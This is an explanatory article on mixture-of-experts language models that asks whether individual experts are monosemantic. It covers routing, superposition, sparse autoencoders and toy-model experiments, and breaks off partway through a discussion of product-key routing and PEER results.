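# Mixture-of-experts models designed for monosemantic experts

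## What is a monosemantic expert?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer is a part of a neural network that contains many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each input. Most of the strongest language models have such layers. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) found in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the ten top-ranked models with disclosed architectures were all MoEs. An expert is monosemantic if it represents one concept that a person can name, such as chemical compounds or US states.

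If each expert had one meaning, an analyst could tell which concepts a model used on a sentence by noting which experts ran, and could remove a piece of knowledge by deleting the experts that held it. But "monosemantic" began as a word for single neurons, and an expert usually contains hundreds or thousands of neurons. The word has no obvious meaning for a whole expert, and papers use it in different ways.

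### From the feed-forward layer to the MoE layer

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it carries a vector, typically a list of some thousands of numbers, from layer to layer. This vector is the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers work on each token by itself. Neither kind overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

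$$r_{\text{new}} = r + \Delta r_{\text{attention}} + \Delta r_{\text{feed-forward}}$$

A feed-forward layer first multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $U$ to get a longer vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry, giving $h = \sigma(Ux)$. It then multiplies $h$ by a second matrix $V$ to get its update, $Vh$, which has the original length. The entries of $h$ are the neurons. An active neuron adds its column of $V$ to the residual stream, in proportion to its activation. For example, one neuron might be active on the names of countries, and its column might make the name of a capital city more likely as the next word. Many recent models use two input matrices, $h = \text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls the entries of $h$ neurons in that case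 too.

An MoE layer puts $N$ feed-forward networks $E_1, \dots, E_N$ where the single one used to be, each with its own weights, and adds a router that picks among them. Mu and Lin (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts*, explain why designers chose the feed-forward layer for this: it accounts for a large share of a transformer's computation, while replacing attention would disrupt the architecture's core mechanism. The router is usually one matrix, with a row $w_i$ for each expert. It works as follows:

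$$s_i = w_i \cdot x \qquad \text{(a score for every expert)}$$

$$\mathcal{K} = \text{the } k \text{ experts with the highest scores}$$

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{K}} e^{s_j}} \text{ for } i \in \mathcal{K}, \quad g_i = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

The layer adds $y$ to the residual stream. Experts outside $\mathcal{K}$ have weight zero, so the computer never has to run them.

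Take a layer with 8 experts and $k = 2$, and shrink the residual stream to three numbers. A token arrives with $x = (1.0, -0.5, 2.0)$. Suppose the router's row for expert 2 is $(0.7, 0.4, 0.8)$. The score is then $0.7 - 0.2 + 1.6 = 2.1$. Doing the same for the other seven rows might give:

| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.9 | −1.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
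| Weight | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The router selects experts 2 and 6, with weights of $e^{2.1}/(e^{2.1}+e^{1.4}) \approx 0.67$ and 0.33. If expert 2 outputs $(0.6, 0, -0.3)$ and expert 6 outputs $(-0.3, 0.9, 0)$, the weighted sum is about $(0.30, 0.30, -0.20)$, and the token leaves the layer as $(1.30, -0.20, 1.80)$. The next token may go to two different experts. Some models first compute the exponential weights over all eight experts, then keep only two. Here that gives 0.45 and 0.22, and dividing both by their sum gives 0.67 and 0.33 again. Models that skip the division get a smaller update.

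The active-expert ratio in this example is 2/8, or 0.25. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, has the same ratio. According to Mu and Lin, it has 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. Newer models route more sparsely. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which appears in many of the studies discussed here, runs 8 of 128 experts per layer, a ratio of about 0.06.

The score depends on $x$ only through its products with the router's rows. As Ye and colleagues point out, any component of the residual stream at right angles to all of those rows has no influence on which experts run, although the experts that do run still process it. This matters for interpretation because an expert's input can include information that the router did not use to select it.

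### An efficiency device with a side effect

The idea of dividing a task among separate networks is older than language models. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) described a training procedure in which each of several networks learns to handle a subset of the training cases. The procedure split a vowel discrimination task into subtasks that very simple experts could solve. Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, found that the input to the gating network, the precursor of today's router, strongly influenced how the system divided the task.

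Those early systems generally ran every expert on every input, so dividing the labor saved no computation. To save computation, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, ran only the $k$ experts with the highest router scores. They trained language models with between 4 and 4,096 experts, running four per input so that the computation per token stayed roughly constant. The largest had 24 percent lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than the one with four experts. They also had to add a load-balancing penalty, because the router otherwise tended to choose the same few experts.

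The same paper also printed examples of text routed to particular experts. In a translation model with 2,048 experts in a layer, one expert's highest-weighted inputs were words such as "researchers" and "innovation", another's were words for speed, and a third's were the article "a" in phrases like "plays a central". These examples show that specialized experts can arise without anyone designing for them, but they cover only the top inputs of three experts, so they don't show how common such experts are.

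Interpretability later became a goal of its own. In *Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability*, Pavlitska, Hubschneider and colleagues (2022) called interpretability an "intriguing side effect" of sparse MoE layers and studied it by adding these layers to image classifiers. Some experts concentrated on groups such as flowers or animals, though nobody had sorted the images beforehand. Pavlitska and colleagues also noted that experts in language models had so far specialized mostly in shallow concepts. Mu and Lin (2025) listed interpretability among the opportunities that MoE models offer beyond efficiency.

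### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

To say that a part of a network has one meaning, researchers first need an account of what meanings look like inside a network. The usual one treats a feature, meaning some property of the input that the model represents, as a direction in activation space. "This text is in French" might be one direction and "this is a chess move" another. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, write a vector of activations as

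$$h = \sum_i \alpha_i f_i + b$$

where $f_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $b$ is a constant offset.

A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to each other. Superposition occurs when a model stores more than $m$ features, so that some of their directions overlap. For example, three features can lie in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only feature A is present, at strength 1, then reading along A gives 1, but reading along B or C gives −0.5 even though neither is present. This false reading, called interference, does little harm when one feature is present at a time, because a function that sets negative values to zero removes it. But if A and B are both present at strength 1, each reads as only 0.5. Superposition is therefore useful when features seldom occur together, and most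 features of text are rare.

A neuron is monosemantic if it is active for only one concept, and polysemantic if it is active for several unrelated ones, such as Korean text and chess notation. Superposition makes polysemantic neurons hard to avoid, but it is not the only cause. Chaudhari and colleagues note that features can be at right angles to one another and still not line up with the neurons. For example, two features with directions $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$ do not interfere, but the first neuron is active for both. Despite this distinction, they use "more monosemantic" as shorthand for "less superposition", which matters when comparing their results with measurements on neurons.

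Where neurons are hard to read, the standard remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It rewrites each activation vector as a few active entries from a large dictionary. In the notation of Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*,

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

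The vector $z$ is much longer than $x$, TopK sets all but its largest entries to zero, and training minimizes the squared difference between $x$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each entry of $z$ is an SAE latent. For the token "Danube", the few active latents might be ones for river names, Central Europe and proper nouns in mid-sentence. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE with $2^{20}$ latents, a little over a million, for a single layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The reconstruction is never exact, and training an SAE for every layer takes a lot of compute, which is one reason people would like experts that can be interpreted without one.

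### Three claims in one word

Calling an expert monosemantic can mean that each neuron inside it is active for one concept. This is the sense closest to the term's original meaning. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025), for example, states that the term refers to hidden neurons.

It can also be a claim about the expert's output, that whatever the expert adds to the residual stream, when it adds anything substantial, is always the same sort of thing. Testing this requires knowing how much an expert contributes. Herbst and colleagues observe that an expert the router has picked may still output a vector close to zero, so they measure the length of the weighted output, $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$, instead of relying on the router's choice. Zhuo and colleagues split the activation of every SAE latent into the parts due to each expert, which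 is possible because the layer's output is a sum of the experts' weighted outputs. At layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the highest router weight among the eight running experts averaged 0.23, while the largest single share of a latent's activation averaged 0.51, so contributions to a given latent were much more concentrated in one expert than the router's weights were.

Calling an expert monosemantic can also be a claim about routing, namely that the tokens the router sends to it share one concept. Lasy and colleagues call routing monosemantic if a single concept or domain explains it, and polysemantic if explaining it takes several unrelated ones.

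An invented expert with just two neurons is enough to pull the claims apart. Each row below is a different version of it.

| Tokens the router sends | Neurons | What the expert adds | Does each neuron have one meaning? | Does the output? | Does the routing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess moves and river names | One is active on chess moves, the other on rivers | Chess terms for moves, country names for rivers | Yes | No | No |
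| River names and commas | One is active on both, the other on commas only | Country names for rivers, nothing for commas | No | Yes | No |
| River names | One is active in textbooks, the other in song lyrics | Country names in textbooks, rhymes in lyrics | Yes | No | Yes |

In the river-and-comma version, the two neurons' outputs cancel on commas. Say the first neuron writes a direction $v$ that favors country names, and the second writes $-v$. On "Danube" only the first is active, at 0.8, and the expert adds $0.8v$. On a comma both are active at 0.8, and the expert adds $0.8v - 0.8v = 0$. An analyst who looked at the first neuron, or at the list of routed tokens, would think the expert mixes rivers and commas, but it affects the model only on rivers. Herbst and colleagues expect a similar mismatch in real models, where an expert that does a structural job such as closing brackets may receive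 tokens from any subject but still makes the same words more likely.

The literature often moves from a claim about an expert's neurons to a claim about the whole expert. Herbst and colleagues first find that neurons in experts are less polysemantic than neurons in ordinary feed-forward layers. They then reason that if an expert consists mostly of single-concept neurons, and the router sends it only a coherent family of tokens, the expert as a whole should perform one recognizable task. The chess-and-rivers expert has single-concept neurons but no such task, so the argument depends heavily on the condition about routing, which is disputed. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 SAE latents that best predict when each expert runs in OLMoE-1B-7B, a model that Herbst and colleagues also studied, and grouped them by meaning. At the deepest layer they tested, an expert's 20 latents fell into 10.8 clusters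 on average, where one coherent domain would give 1 and a random draw about 16.6. Herbst and colleagues also have direct evidence for coherent experts, from written labels that a language model could match to new text, but they chose the text for those labels by the size of the expert's output. They could therefore be largely right about what experts contribute, while Lasy and colleagues are largely right about what the router sends them.

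### Designing readable experts and testing ordinary ones

Some researchers design MoE layers so that training produces interpretable experts. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary models have too few experts, so each one has to cover unrelated concepts. They raise the number to 262,144 per layer and illustrate the result with the tokens that get the highest routing scores: fragments of chemical formulas for one expert, US states for another, and separate experts for the "Bay" of "Bay Area" and the "Bay" of "Bayesian". These examples are evidence about routing, and only for the highest-scoring tokens. Yang and colleagues focus on neurons instead. Their model, MoE-X, changes the activation function inside each expert and routes tokens to the experts it predicts will have the fewest active neurons.

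Other researchers look for interpretable structure in MoE models that were trained only for performance. Herbst and colleagues compared neurons across 12 models, some with experts and some without. Zhuo and colleagues found experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B for Java and for front-end web code, which are narrower categories than code as a whole. Ye and colleagues conclude that single experts are polysemantic and that meaning lies in the sequence of experts a token visits across layers. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) is more skeptical. Its analysis found that similar hidden states produce similar routing and that the resulting patterns are hard for people to interpret.

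The value of special designs depends on how interpretable the experts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models are. If standard training already produces experts that people can interpret, a purpose-built architecture must do clearly better to justify its extra constraints. Otherwise, redesign may be the only way to get such experts. Researchers who study ordinary models and those who design new ones both expect, to different degrees, that running few experts per token reduces the pressure toward superposition.

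## Why might sparse routing reduce superposition?

The expectation rests on an argument about efficient computation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that a dense network, one without experts, computes every neuron on every token. Neurons for German run on French text too. If a feature appears on one token in 1,000, a neuron dedicated to it is useless on the other 999. The network uses its computation more efficiently if several rare features share a neuron, even though they then interfere with each other somewhat.

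Suppose, though, that a network could skip every inactive neuron. Take 1,000 features that each appear on one token in 1,000, and store them either in 1,000 dedicated neurons or in 100 neurons that hold ten features each. A shared neuron is active about ten times as often as a dedicated one, because any of its ten features activates it. The costs then come out like this:

| | 100 shared neurons | 1,000 dedicated neurons |
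|---|---|---|
| Neurons computed per token in a dense network | 100 | 1,000 |
| Neurons computed per token if inactive ones cost nothing | about 1 | about 1 |

If inactive neurons use no compute, having features share neurons saves no compute and still causes interference, so dedicated neurons are better. In preliminary comparisons of loss reduction per activation, Elhage and colleagues found that superposition did worse than dedicated dimensions, though it matched them in the limit.

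An MoE layer is a crude version of such a network, since it can skip neurons only a whole expert at a time. Because of this similarity, Elhage and colleagues expected MoE models to have less superposition. They cautiously offered MoE models as a sign that competitive models without superposition might be possible, not necessarily as the way to build them.

### How much difference could routing make?

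Within an active expert, the usual incentive for superposition remains, because the model computes all of that expert's neurons for every token it receives. The only difference is that features are less rare among those tokens. If tokens spread evenly over the experts, each expert in a layer that runs 8 of 128 receives one token in 16. A feature can therefore be at most 16 times as common among an expert's tokens as in the text overall. A feature that appears on one token in 1,000 overall would appear on at most about one in 62 of the expert's tokens.

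That is still rare enough to favor sharing, at least in the smallest case, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through. Two independent features, each either present (1) or absent (0), have to fit into one number. The network can store $h = f_1 - f_2$, reading $f_1$ from positive values and $f_2$ from negative ones. This fails only when both features are present, because then $h = 0$ and both are read as absent. If each feature appears with probability $p$, the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing only $f_1$ gives an error of $p$, so sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 1/62$, the error from sharing is about 31 times smaller.

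Routing thus largely preserves the incentive for rare features to share neurons. It helps mainly by allowing more neurons for the same computation per token. The layer with 128 experts has 16 times as many neurons as a dense layer the size of its eight running experts, so each neuron has fewer features to represent.

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks to recover 512 features from 64 numbers and found that adding neurons produced more monosemantic ones. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 of the features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. However, computation grew with the number of neurons, and simple attempts to offset this by making the network sparse raised the loss substantially. Routing is a more elaborate way to try to limit this computation.

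### The toy mixture of experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson tested the idea by adding experts to the main toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The original is a small autoencoder. Its input $x$ lists the strengths of $n$ artificial features, each of which is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses this list to $m$ numbers and tries to restore it:

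$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction the model uses for feature $i$. Training minimizes the squared error, with more weight on features the experimenter has marked as important. Unlike in a language model, the features are known in advance, so superposition is visible directly in $W$.

In the mixture version each expert $e$ has a matrix $W^{(e)}$ of its own, and a router reads $x$ to choose which expert compresses and restores it. A feature then interferes only with other features in the same expert. Chaudhari and colleagues adapted two measures from the dense model. One is feature dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself:

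$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length one. A feature at right angles to all others has $D_i = 1$. Two features in opposite directions each have $D_i = 1/2$. For three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the sum in the denominator is $1 + 1/4 + 1/4$, so each has $D_i = 2/3$. Shi and colleagues note that these fractions cannot add up to more than $m$.

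The other measure is the number of features per dimension, $\lVert W \rVert_F^2 / m$, where $\lVert W \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the columns of $W$. A column has length about 1 if the model fully represents its feature and about 0 if the model ignores it, so the sum roughly counts the represented features. The three features in a plane give $3/2$.

### Less superposition, at a price

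The main comparison used 100 equally important features and kept the total number of dimensions at 20:

| Model | Experts | Experts running ($k$) | Dimensions per expert | Dimensions running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | none | n/a | 20 in all | 20 |
| Mixture | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Mixture | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Mixture | 20 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The mixtures showed less superposition than the dense model but restored the features less accurately at every level of feature sparsity. Their loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 higher, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the losses as comparable and suggest that MoE models may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance". That description is generous given the higher losses, although the mixtures ran only a quarter or a fifth of the dimensions.

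The original argument was about mixture-of-experts and dense models that use equal computation, where the mixture has more neurons to spread its features over. A comparison at equal total parameters does not quite test that argument, because the mixture no longer has extra neurons. Any fall in superposition then needs another explanation.

One likely explanation is that the mixtures represent fewer features. If the four-expert model uses its experts equally, its average number of features per dimension is roughly the total number of features in all four experts divided by 20. The dense model's score is also divided by 20, so a lower score for the mixture means that its experts together hold fewer features, even when a feature held by two experts is counted twice. Leaving features out lowers interference and would explain some of the extra loss, but it is a less attractive way to make a model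 interpretable than storing the same features more cleanly.

The formula for features per dimension also distorts the scores for the other two mixtures. It weights each running expert's count by its router weight, then multiplies the total by $1/k$. Router weights normally add up to one over the running experts, so the weighted total is already an average, and the extra factor lowers it for no reason connected with superposition. Suppose two experts run with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and each holds 3 features per dimension. The weighted total is correctly $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 3 = 3$, but the factor of $1/2$ reduces it to 1.5. The factor would be correct if every running expert counted with weight one. It doesn't affect the four-expert model, where $k = 1$, but it halves the score of the ten-expert model and divides that of the twenty-expert model by five, so only the four-expert model gives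 a clean comparison with the dense one on this measure.

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that network sparsity, their term for the active-expert ratio, describes these models better than the sparsity or importance of the features. This comparison provides little evidence about that, since the ratios barely differ (0.25, 0.2 and 0.25). Their other experiments are better evidence because they vary the number of experts with $k$ fixed at 1.

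### No sharp transitions

A dense toy model either ignores a feature, stores it in superposition or gives it a dimension of its own. Elhage and colleagues trained models in which two features competed for a single dimension, varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of one. They found that the model's treatment of that feature changed abruptly rather than gradually, and called this a phase change. They considered this hopeful because, if superposition has a sharp boundary, it is entirely absent on the other side, and researchers might find a way to push real models there.

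Chaudhari and colleagues looked for such boundaries in mixtures that run one expert at a time but found none. Even with only two experts, changing a feature's sparsity or importance caused no sudden jump. Some of this smoothness could come from noise, because the mixtures were harder to train. As experts were added, average loss fell, but results varied more between neighboring settings, even though each result was the best of ten runs. If the finding is right, adding experts should reduce superposition gradually, with no threshold past which it vanishes.

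### One expert for every combination

Chaudhari and colleagues describe how a mixture could in principle avoid superposition entirely, assuming that no more than $a$ features are ever present at once. Every possible set of $a$ features gets its own expert, with a separate dimension for each feature in the set. The router picks the expert that matches the features present, and that expert reconstructs them perfectly.

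With 20 features, two of them present, the number of experts is

$$\binom{20}{2} = \frac{20 \times 19}{2} = 190$$

An ordinary router can make the choice if each expert's row has a 1 for both of its features and a 0 everywhere else. If feature 3 is present at strength 0.9 and feature 7 at 0.4, the expert for that pair scores 1.3. An expert that has feature 3 but not 7 scores 0.9, and one that has feature 7 but not 3 scores 0.4.

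The number of experts soon becomes absurd:

| Features | Present at once | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 190 |
| 20 | 5 | 15,504 |
| 100 | 2 | 4,950 |
| 100 | 5 | 75,287,520 |
| 1,000 | 10 | about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ |

Fewer experts are needed if each is larger, because one expert can serve many combinations of features. An expert with five dimensions has room for ten pairs of features, and 21 such experts are enough to cover all 190 pairs of 20 features. But if ten of 1,000 features are present at a time, covering every combination would take at least 15 billion experts, even with 100 dimensions each.

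This construction needs more storage than a dense model. The 190 experts have 380 dimensions between them, while a dense model could give 20 features a dimension each with just 20. However, the mixture runs only two dimensions per input instead of 20. Each expert stands for a pair of features, so the experts are not monosemantic in the everyday sense. Each feature is also in 19 experts, so an analyst who wanted to delete feature 3 would have to edit all 19.

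Much of the combinatorial growth in the number of experts comes from running only one at a time. If the layer ran two, 20 experts with one feature each would cover every pair of those features, provided that the router weights did not distort the features' strengths. Running several tiny experts together from a large pool can therefore avoid superposition with far fewer experts than having one for every combination.

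### Does the starting point matter?

The construction shows that a mixture without superposition exists, but training may not find one. Jermyn and colleagues had found that toy networks with the same loss could have very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending on the learning rate and the initial weights. Chaudhari and colleagues asked whether the router's initial weights have a similar effect in mixtures.

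To do so they needed a definition of which features belong to an expert. With $k = 1$, expert $i$ runs on the inputs for which its score is the highest:

$$(w_i - w_j) \cdot x > 0 \quad \text{for every other expert } j$$

Multiplying $x$ by a positive number preserves these inequalities, and if two inputs satisfy them, so does their sum. The inputs that go to an expert therefore form a convex cone, a wedge-shaped region that extends outward from zero. If an input containing only one feature goes to expert $i$ at one strength, it goes there at every positive strength. In that case, Chaudhari and colleagues say that the expert "occupies" the feature.

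They trained 200 models with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each. Half the models started with standard random weights. In the other half, the router's initial weights assigned each expert its own group of features. Counting the features that each expert represented with little interference gave:

| Monosemantic features in the expert | Experts, random start | Experts, aligned start |
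|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | 335 |
| 1 | 387 | 382 |
| 2 | 138 | 227 |
| 3 | 13 | 47 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

The aligned start raised the average number of monosemantic features per expert from 0.7 to 1.0. Both numbers are low for experts with ten dimensions. Each model had 100 dimensions in total, enough for every feature to have its own, yet about a third of the experts had no monosemantic features even with the aligned start.

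The router tended to choose the expert that held a feature when that feature appeared alone. Among experts with one monosemantic feature, it did so 67 percent of the time, and 100 percent of the time after an aligned start. When other features were also present, the figures were 18 and 24 percent. Most inputs that contained the feature therefore went to a different expert, so a list of which expert holds which feature would be a poor guide to how these models process ordinary inputs.

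The results also depended on feature importance. In smaller models with 20 features, experts represented only the more important features monosemantically. When the first of four experts started with the five most important features, it kept four of them monosemantic, and the other three experts had no monosemantic features. With equal importance, every feature ended up in superposition, though an expert's initial features had less interference than the others. The models with unequal importance are weak evidence about routing because their sparsity was 0.1, meaning each feature was present in nine out of ten inputs. Even a dense model gains little from superposition when features are that common.

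The idea of occupying a feature also breaks down when more than one expert runs. Consider three experts, two features and $k = 2$:

| Expert | Router row | Score, feature 1 only | Score, feature 2 only | Score, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Expert A is among the top two experts for each feature alone, but not when the features appear together. Changing the strength of an input still does not move it out of A's region, but the region is no longer convex. It is a union of cones, so the sum of two inputs in it can fall outside. An analyst could not infer how A handles the combination from how it handles each feature alone. Most current language models run several experts per token, so the geometric argument does not apply to them.

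### From toy features to text

The toy features are also independent, whereas features in real text are correlated. Chemical symbols, for example, tend to appear near other chemical symbols. Elhage and colleagues found that dense toy models tend to place features that occur together at right angles, and features that never occur together in opposite directions. The effect of routing on superposition should therefore depend on which features end up in the same expert. An expert for chemistry alone would have to keep its features well apart, while one that handled both chemistry and French poetry could let them overlap with little interference. Lasy and colleagues argue that routers benefit from such pairings. The toy router's task is also easier because it reads each feature separately, whereas a language model's router reads the residual stream, where the features may already be in superposition.

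Another limit is that "monosemantic" here means only low interference between features. The toy model cannot show anything about single neurons because its hidden layer has no nonlinearity. Rotating all of the layer's directions together therefore changes how the features line up with the neurons, but leaves the outputs and the superposition score the same.

Removing superposition would not by itself make neurons readable. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several features. They explain why using a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but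 must guess among three tokens for the other features, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it responds to A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The same arithmetic applies to a router that chooses between two experts with one fixed prediction each.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not produce fully monosemantic language models. Their supporting example depends on cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, and they note that squared error need not favor polysemantic neurons in the same way. The toy mixtures use squared error, so they omit a pressure toward polysemantic neurons that acts on experts in real language models. Direct evidence about neurons must come from trained language models, where Herbst and colleagues found that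 one neuron in an expert is often enough to detect a concept.

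## How can a layer choose among a million experts?

The case for less superposition was strongest for a network that could skip each inactive neuron individually. An MoE layer with single-neuron experts comes close to this, but it needs a huge number of experts, and an ordinary router is too slow to choose among them.

Suppose the residual stream has 2,048 numbers and the layer has 1,048,576 experts, which is $1{,}024^2$. An ordinary router scores each expert with its own row of 2,048 weights, so it needs about 2.1 billion multiplications per token. Running 128 one-neuron experts needs about 0.5 million, because each has one input vector and one output vector. Choosing the experts would therefore take about 4,000 times as much computation as running them.

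Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) solved this problem for a related design in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*. Their memory layer stores a fixed vector in each of many slots and outputs a weighted sum of the few that best match the token. When the layer scored a separate key for every slot, a small language model processed 35,000 words per second with 16,384 slots, but only 1,200 with about a million. With product keys, the model processed about 36,000 words per second at both sizes.

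### Searching by halves

Every expert or memory slot has a key, and a small query network turns the token's vector $x$ into a query $q$ of the same length as the keys. An expert's score is the product of its key with $q$. Product keys avoid storing a million separate keys. The layer has two sets of 1,024 sub-keys, each half as long as a full key, and expert $(i, j)$ gets its key by joining sub-key $c_i$ from the first set to sub-key $c'_j$ from the second. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two halves of the query, the expert's score is

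$$q \cdot k_{ij} = q_1 \cdot c_i + q_2 \cdot c'_j$$

The search for the best $k$ experts then works as follows:

1. Score the first set of sub-keys against $q_1$ and the second set against $q_2$.
2. Keep the $k$ best sub-keys from each set.
3. Add the two scores for each of the $k^2$ possible pairs, and keep the $k$ best pairs.

Take a layer with four sub-keys per set, and so 16 experts, with $k = 2$:

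| Sub-key | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the first set | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Score in the second set | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The search keeps sub-keys 1 and 3 from the first set and 2 and 3 from the second. The four pairs score 1.7 for (1, 2), 1.5 for (3, 2), 1.2 for (1, 3) and 1.0 for (3, 3), so experts (1, 2) and (3, 2) run.

This shortcut always finds the top $k$ experts. If $c_i$ is not among the $k$ best sub-keys of the first set, then $k$ other sub-keys in that set score higher. Pairing each of them with $c'_j$ gives $k$ experts that score higher than expert $(i, j)$, because $c'_j$ adds the same amount to every score. So $(i, j)$ cannot be in the top $k$. The same argument works for the second set. If there are ties, the search may return a different expert, but only one with an equal score.

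For 1,048,576 experts, step 1 makes 2,048 comparisons of half-length vectors. This takes as much arithmetic as 1,024 full-length comparisons, about a thousandth of what an exhaustive search needs. With $k = 16$, step 3 scores only 256 candidate pairs, using one addition for each.

The drawback is that the router cannot score experts independently, because experts in the same row or column of the grid share half a key. For any query, the scores of experts (1, 1) and (2, 2) add up to the same total as those of (1, 2) and (2, 1). A search that retrieves both (1, 1) and (2, 2) must therefore also retrieve (1, 2) or (2, 1), unless there are ties. This matters when interpreting an expert, which may run partly because of the half-keys it shares with others in its row or column.

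The restriction seems to help training. Lample and colleagues' model, which had 147,456 slots, used 99.6 percent of them and had a perplexity of 20.7 with product keys, compared with 10.1 percent and 22.1 with separate keys. This is probably because each sub-key belongs to hundreds of slots, so it still gets training signal when most of them are idle.

### One neuron per expert

In *Mixture of A Million Experts* (2024), Xu Owen He of Google DeepMind used product keys to retrieve small networks instead of stored vectors. The layer's name is PEER, for parameter efficient expert retrieval. Each expert has an input vector $u_i$ and an output vector $v_i$:

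$$e_i(x) = \sigma(u_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

A memory slot always contributes the same vector, scaled by its router weight. A PEER expert's contribution also depends on how well the token matches $u_i$, and with ReLU as $\sigma$, that contribution can be zero.

One neuron can do little by itself, so a PEER layer runs several searches at once. Each of its $H$ retrieval heads has its own query network and picks its own $k$ experts, but all the heads share one pool of experts and one set of keys. If $\mathcal{K}_h$ is the set of experts that head $h$ retrieves and $g_{h,i}$ is the weight it gives expert $i$, the layer computes

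$$f(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}_h} g_{h,i}(x)\, \sigma(u_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

The main experiments used 8 heads with $k = 16$, and therefore 128 neurons per token. Stack their input vectors as the rows of a matrix $U_x$, put their output vectors in the columns of $V_x$, and place the router weights on the diagonal of $G_x$. The equation becomes

$$f(x) = V_x\, G_x\, \sigma(U_x x)$$

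This is a feed-forward layer with 128 neurons, except that it has the extra weights in $G_x$ and assembles its matrices afresh for each token. The networks for "Danube" and "Rhine" might share 90 neurons and differ in the other 38. Xu Owen He argues that sharing neurons this way, instead of tying each one to a larger expert, makes better use of the parameters.

### Results at equal compute

The main experiment compared four designs at two training budgets, $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations. For each design, Xu Owen He trained models of several sizes on C4, a collection of web text. Larger models saw fewer tokens, which kept the total computation fixed, and the best size then represented the design. The sparse models differed from the dense ones only in the middle block, where another layer replaced the feed-forward layer. The replacement was an ordinary MoE layer with 128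 full-size experts, a product-key memory with 1,048,576 slots, or a PEER layer with 1,048,576 experts. Perplexities on C4 and on the Pile, another text collection, were as follows:

| Layer in the middle block | C4, smaller budget | C4, larger budget | Pile, smaller budget | Pile, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 23.84 | 18.31 | 24.55 | 18.19 |
| Ordinary MoE | 21.41 | 17.12 | 23.26 | 17.41 |
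| Product-key memory | 21.92 | 17.36 | 20.49 | 16.34 |
| PEER | 20.63 | 16.45 | 19.01 | 14.99 |

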